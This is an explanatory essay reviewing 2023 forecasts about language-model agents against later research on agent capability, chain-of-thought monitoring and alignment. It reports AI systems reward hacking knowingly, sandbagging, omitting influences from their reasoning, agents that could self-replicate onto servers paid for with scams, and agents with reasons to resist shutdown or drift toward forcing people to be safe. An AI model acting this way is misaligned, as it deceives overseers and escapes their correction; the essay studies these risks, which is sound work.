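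Agents remain weak mostly at work that is hard to check, as the account of training would predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could solve software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than another recent Anthropic model on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

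OpenAI described the same division of labour in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The system is far more capable than AutoGPT, which struggled to write blog posts from a list, but it doesn't yet have the general competence that Herd's first claim was about.

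### How much the scaffold contributed

In 2023, Herd and one of his critics disagreed about whether a better scaffold could make a weak agent strong. Most of the later evidence suggests that the gains came from better models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR tested most models in the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and its preview version. If the scaffold hardly changed while the time horizon grew, the growth must have come mainly from the models. The comparison is less reliable for newer models because METR now picks a scaffold to suit each one and sometimes uses the developer's own.

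METR also ran a small experiment for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Working programmers had a similar impression of earlier releases. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had each improved only incrementally, but enough that they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

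The scaffold still matters, though. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5 can be sensitive to scaffolding, and it later raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, by changing two settings around the model. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other turned on "compaction", which condenses a long record so that the model can keep working from it. The Dungeons & Dragons player of 2023 did something similar to compaction by writing summaries by hand.

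Herd's critic was therefore right that a loop couldn't supply an ability the model lacked, but wrong to take AutoGPT's failure as a sign that the architecture might be safe. The same kind of loop gradually became powerful as people put better models in it, which also counts against the critic's view that a model would be dangerous almost out of the box or not at all. Herd was right that planning and self-checking would add a great deal, but expected programmers to add more of both from outside the model than they did. The commenter who expected larger gains from training models to work inside a scaffold made the best forecast in that thread.

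Herd had inferred from AutoGPT that hobbyists could make an agent more intelligent without a large company's resources. They could improve its memory and tools, but most of the improvement in reasoning came from expensive training, so the companies that make the models largely set the pace of progress.

### Bots, three years later

The sixth claim was that bots would fill the internet and be "doing stuff" within a year, by April 2024. It was wrong because, as Herd's retrospective explains, agents then could not reason reliably over many steps or read the web well.

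The scene Herd had imagined arrived in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose creator had left most of the coding to AI. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the forum writer eggsyntax (2026) described an intense wave of interest from late January. By March, OpenClaw was the most popular software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and people had copied its code about 51,000 times to modify it. Its design descends from AutoGPT, a free scaffold that anyone can connect to a model. Coding agents spread among professionals at the same time, and Willison called 2026 the year that engineering with agents took off.

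OpenClaw also had Moltbook, a supposed social network for agents, which had lost nearly all its momentum by March. It was hard to tell which posts came from agents acting more or less on their own, which came from agents following detailed prompts, and which people had faked. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, though OpenClaw's popularity shows that a great many people wanted an agent.

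### Public alarm

Herd predicted that watching agents think would shift public opinion. Americans did become wary of AI. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* cites Politico figures showing that about 80% of Americans wanted robust regulation and fewer than 20% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

This is much harder to attribute to agents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that until September 2026 the backlash against AI was mainly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The mood in Washington then changed within days. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds within a decade at over 10%. A security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that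 hosts AI models, had already alarmed politicians.

That is the sort of scare Herd told readers to prepare for, but it spread through news reports and warnings from insiders. Few people had read an agent's chain of thought. Moltbook came closest to showing the public how agents think, but its audience couldn't trust what they saw. Herd's prediction of more scares has held up better than his explanation for them.

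Herd returned to the subject in November 2025 with *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, a post about AI progress and public alarm. In 2023 he had no idea how public fear would play out in politics, but by August 2026 he was arguing that the 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial to how AI turns out.

### Who controls the agents

The ninth claim was that many people would control their own AGIs. So far, many people control agents, but most of those agents depend on models that a few companies own. Axios pointed out that these companies also have a head start, because they work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

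Eggsyntax, who cited Herd's work on agents, explained why controlling the model might not be enough. A large model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, can take up a terabyte and are hard to steal. But about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Suppose an owner tells her agent to copy itself overnight. The agent uses her account to rent a server, downloads the free OpenClaw program, adds its own personality files and starts the copy. This is harmless, because the owner asked for it and can shut down both agents. The danger would come from an agent that paid for its own server, perhaps with money from scams or odd jobs, and had nobody in charge of it. Copies that spread better would then become more common, as with living things.

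Hosting companies could shut down an agent's servers, payment firms could cut off its money, and model companies could refuse to answer its requests. Refusal by model companies was the strongest check in early 2026, when only the most advanced models could run an agent for long. This check gets weaker as downloadable models catch up, because an agent can switch to one without changing its personality files. Herd made this point in 2023 in reply to a reader who wanted OpenAI to monitor its own models.

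Eggsyntax expected the harm to resemble that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. Viruses can still be hard to eradicate. Police from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. Herd's larger fear would come true only if privately owned agents became capable of world-ending attacks, and nothing about OpenClaw suggests they are close.

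Herd's attention moved from hobbyists to whoever controls the most powerful systems. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd considered what happens if AGIs faithfully follow instructions. The people giving the instructions could still be in conflict, and Herd's short answer to the title was "maybe, it's complicated". On a profile page, Herd expects instruction-following AGI to leave several people in charge of superintelligent AIs, which would be dangerous but might be manageable. Herd also warns there that selfish people could use obedient AI to seize control.

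In August 2026, Herd considered the opposite arrangement in two posts. In one, Herd examined how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few. In the other, Herd argued that extreme concentration of power over superintelligence has advantages that aren't obvious. Herd had tolerated the idea of breaking all encryption in 2023 because the alternative seemed to be letting the leading AGI control the whole world, but was now willing to make part of the case for something close to that alternative.

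## Whether English goals and reasoning made agents easier to align

In claim 10 of the 2023 post, Herd hoped that people would be able to read an agent's reasoning and set its goals by writing them down. Both hopes came true in a literal sense, since agents in 2026 still take instructions in English and write out much of their thinking. But this makes alignment easier only if the written reasoning shows why the agent acts as it does and the instructions determine what it does.

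### Reading an agent's reasoning

People can read the scaffold's messages and the model's chain of thought, but they can't yet reliably read the network computation that produces them. In AutoGPT, most of the plan was in the scaffold's messages. Reasoning models do much more of the planning in the chain of thought, so claim 10 now depends heavily on how faithfully the chain of thought reflects the network's computation.

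Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

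Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. People who read only a model's answers would also miss many acknowledgments that appear in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

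A model can follow a hint like the professor's without much thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why harder tasks should be different. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction as the model produces each piece of text. A sufficiently long series of steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where the model writes down earlier results and reads them back to build on them. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, but models learn from human text and by default use words much as people do.

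METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports this argument. METR took maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. If the model now succeeded, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer, while others were puzzles that the model could solve only by reasoning in writing. METR counted the reasoning as informative if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7. The dream is invented, but a reader can still follow the working. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have failed this standard.

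METR also had another model look for clue use without seeing the clues. It caught 99.3% of the cases but wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. If one action in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with those error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case it caught. It could still be useful where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the agent can try again. METR's test was also somewhat artificial, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time until METR wrote a special prompt to make it use them.

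In METR's hardest cases, the monitor was looking for the same behaviour that required the reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They used medical cases that the models almost never diagnosed correctly without a chain of thought, and compared how often the models were right with and without a particular fact about the patient. If a model gives the right diagnosis with probability p when it has the fact and q when it doesn't, then at least (p − q)/p of its correct answers depended on the fact. If p were 50% and q were 40%, for example, that would be at least a fifth of them. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either.

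Bürger and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest agents. But they did show that a model can need its chain of thought for a task and still omit from it something that affected the answer. They expect a behaviour to become visible in the chain of thought if the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. In the chess club example, the agent would probably have to write out a scheme to pass the club off as a charity, but it might favour the pub for a reason it never mentions.

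Herd's original phrase, "incredibly easy interpretability", was therefore too strong. His later position in the comments, that the text is not totally trustworthy but a big help, fits the evidence better. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. Training pressure or greater ability can make a model's reasoning less revealing, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds evidence that training can do so. Korbak's group wanted developers to measure how readable each model's reasoning was and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) builds on this by proposing disclosures on five conditions that monitoring depends on. In every failure it found in the literature, at least one of the five conditions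 did not hold.

### Following instructions instead of values

Herd warned in 2023 that a goal written in English, such as "reducing suffering", could still be terrible. He has since come to favour a target that doesn't require anyone to write down a complete set of good values. The AI's central aim would be to do what its authorised users mean by their instructions, and to check with them before doing anything they might seriously regret. If an agent with this aim worked out that the chess club would be happier in the church hall, it would ask before signing a year's lease.

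Herd thinks the biggest advantage of language model agents is that they should accept correction, because companies already train their models to follow instructions as people intend them. If an agent follows instructions, people can tell it to stop, give it a better goal or ask what it is planning, so they don't need to get everything right the first time. They can also tell it to be honest and to help them align its successors.

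In May 2025, Herd described four difficulties in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, one of which undermines the main advantage of instruction-following. An agent whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to resist being shut down or given a different task, because either would stop it from finishing. Developers could make the agent care most about following its next instruction, but then it would have a reason to avoid shutdown so it could receive one. Herd's best suggestion was a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He thought this felt like a clumsy hack, but noted that current models could already rank several goals fairly well.

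The agent also needs a way to recognise its authorised users, handle disagreements between them and determine who takes over if they die. People regularly "jailbreak" language models, or get around their restrictions, and training that puts more weight on obedience could make a model more willing to obey the wrong person. Even an agent that obeys only the right people will carry out their foolish or malicious orders, and the danger grows as more people control powerful AI.

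The fourth problem is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to follow instructions. Nobody knows how these aims will combine in a much more capable system. A reader argued that refusal training gives a model little more than a reflex. The reader thought a model would have to weigh the consequences for other people to handle the huge variety of harmful requests, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. Herd conceded that developers might combine instruction-following with human values, and that the values could end up dominant, by accident or on purpose.

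By then Herd had raised his estimates of both how likely instruction-following was to be the main target for the first AGIs and how hard it would be to achieve. He still expected it to be easier than giving an AI a full set of values. On his profile page, he adds that instruction-following doesn't solve the problem of correcting an AGI that has already escaped human control.

### System 2 alignment

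An agent also has to stick to its instructions over a long task. Herd's plan for this is "System 2 alignment", named after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Companies already want agents to think before they act, check their plans and notice when they are spending money on a pointless subtask. Herd argues that developers can use the same skills for safety with little extra effort. An agent that checks whether a purchase is worth the money can also check whether the user would object to it. System 2 alignment includes the independent review that Herd proposed in 2023. It also includes "thought management", in which the agent or a supervisor checks whether the current line of thought still serves the goal.

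OpenAI provided a real example in December 2024 with deliberative alignment. It first trained a model on examples of reasoning that referred to OpenAI's written safety rules. A second model that could see the rules then scored the first model's answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning that led to good scores. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a forbidden request with a cipher, and o1 refused after recognising in its reasoning that the rules prohibited the request.

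Herd found the tests convincing and the improvement modest but real. He did not consider the method full alignment, however, because it shapes how a model responds to requests and doesn't determine what a more independent agent will pursue over months of work. The method also uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that is supposed to keep the model safe, and he had hoped developers would keep reinforcement learning away from agents.

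Herd thinks some of these methods could work even when the chain of thought isn't fully faithful. A reviewer can judge an action by its likely effects, so it can stop an agent from deleting a customer's records without knowing the agent's reasons. A fresh copy of the same model may also understand shorthand in the reasoning that a person would miss. But Herd considers faithful reasoning the best way to improve humanity's odds of survival. Without it, people could find it very hard to tell whether the safeguards were working.

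### When agents cheat knowingly

A model can understand what people want and still not do it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AI systems that cheated to get good scores, which is called reward hacking. METR concluded that the systems were aware that users didn't want this.

This is a problem for the 2023 argument that an agent can use a language model's common sense to pursue a goal in the way people intend. The systems had the relevant common sense but still cheated. The finding is mildly encouraging for Herd's independent review, because a model that recognises its own cheating might also recognise it in another copy's plan, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer would catch it. Good conduct in a test also might not carry over to real work. Korbak and colleagues point out that models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, which can affect how they behave.

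Some cheating is easy to catch in the chain of thought because models often write phrases such as "Let's hack". Bürger and colleagues report that in earlier studies, monitors caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably but had mixed results with "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

METR's clue detector had an easier task because it only had to detect one known behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 30% of a set of hard tasks when it tries and 20% when it sandbags. Most of its failures would have happened anyway, so any single failure could be genuine, and the gap would become clear only across many matched tasks. If the agent blamed an obstacle that didn't exist, a person reading the record of one task could easily believe it. This would seriously limit claim 10 if people relied on such an agent for AI safety research.

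Cheating knowingly also looks like an example of Herd's fourth problem. Herd worried that reasoning models were a bad idea because their training pushes them hard toward correct answers, which isn't the same as doing what people want. An agent that followed instructions as Herd intended would either do the work honestly or tell its users that it couldn't or wouldn't. One that cheats or sandbags misleads them about what it can do, so it is much harder to correct.

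### Whether the goals stay put

An agent could have these faults when it is released, but even one that starts with good goals may not keep them. Herd raised this problem, which he called alignment stability, in 2023 and returned to it in April 2025 with *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. Agents that can't remember anything new are not very employable, so companies have a strong incentive to give them lasting memory. Much of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as where to file a report. But it might also conclude that the word "person" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion. Its instruction to be helpful and harmless to people would then cover them too, even though the wording hadn't changed.

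Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. The child may not care about animals any more than before, but a new belief changes how the child acts on that concern. Developers can't easily prevent such changes in an agent by blocking dangerous lessons, because the agent often learns them in the same way as useful ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up Herd's argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which warns that an AI could scheme only occasionally at first, then consistently as its memories build up.

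In September 2025, Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* described how an agent might change its goals just by thinking about them. Its example is "SuperClaude", an agent about as capable as a smart, focused person, with good intentions and no hidden objective. While comparing products for a user, SuperClaude finishes sorting the reviews and asks itself why it was doing that. It concludes that it needed the result to judge the product, and that it was judging the product because the user asked. Usually it would then hand over its work. But its habit of checking each subgoal against a larger goal could lead it to ask why it follows the user's requests at all.

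SuperClaude might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and honest in the way its creators intended. Or it might decide that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Its training would have covered ordinary requests, so nobody could be confident how its values would apply once it considered what to do if it were in charge. Herd used to hope that an intelligent agent would protect its original goals from change. He now thinks such an agent would first try to work out what those goals really were, and might then lock in the wrong answer.

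Herd found no experiments that tested this scenario, only related work and anecdotes, including reports of ChatGPT claiming in long conversations to be conscious and to want to survive. He also thought it might not happen, because good character training could lead an agent to settle on good goals however long it reflected, or the agent might see no reason to question its instructions. He wanted researchers to test the idea on current models.

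Herd was one of seven authors of a June 2026 series on agents that keep learning after release. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues regarded existing models as very weak continual learners, though early forms of continual learning already existed, such as the text files in which coding agents keep lessons from previous work. A later post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's goals might change. The agent could pick up bad habits from its job, as a salesperson may become more manipulative. It could try to reduce its many values to one simple principle with terrible implications. Or one agent could pass its goals to others through a shared memory.

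Herd expected agents to reflect on their goals, but acknowledged that several other researchers disagreed. Herd added that some of this reflection would be deliberate. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values carefully and endorse them. Anthropic appears to believe that reflection makes values more robust, whereas in Herd's scenario, reflection could also undo them.

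The series favours agents that store what they learn as text. If an agent writes a new belief about who counts as a person into a file, a monitor can find it and a developer can delete it, whereas the same belief may be invisible if the agent learns it through changes to the network's weights. But an agent can also easily copy text, as eggsyntax warned. The larger problem is commercial. Herd originally hoped that the easiest agents to build would also be the easiest to read, but *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that agents that learn only through text might be outcompeted. It says there is a strong case that some kinds of effective learning will require changes to the weights.
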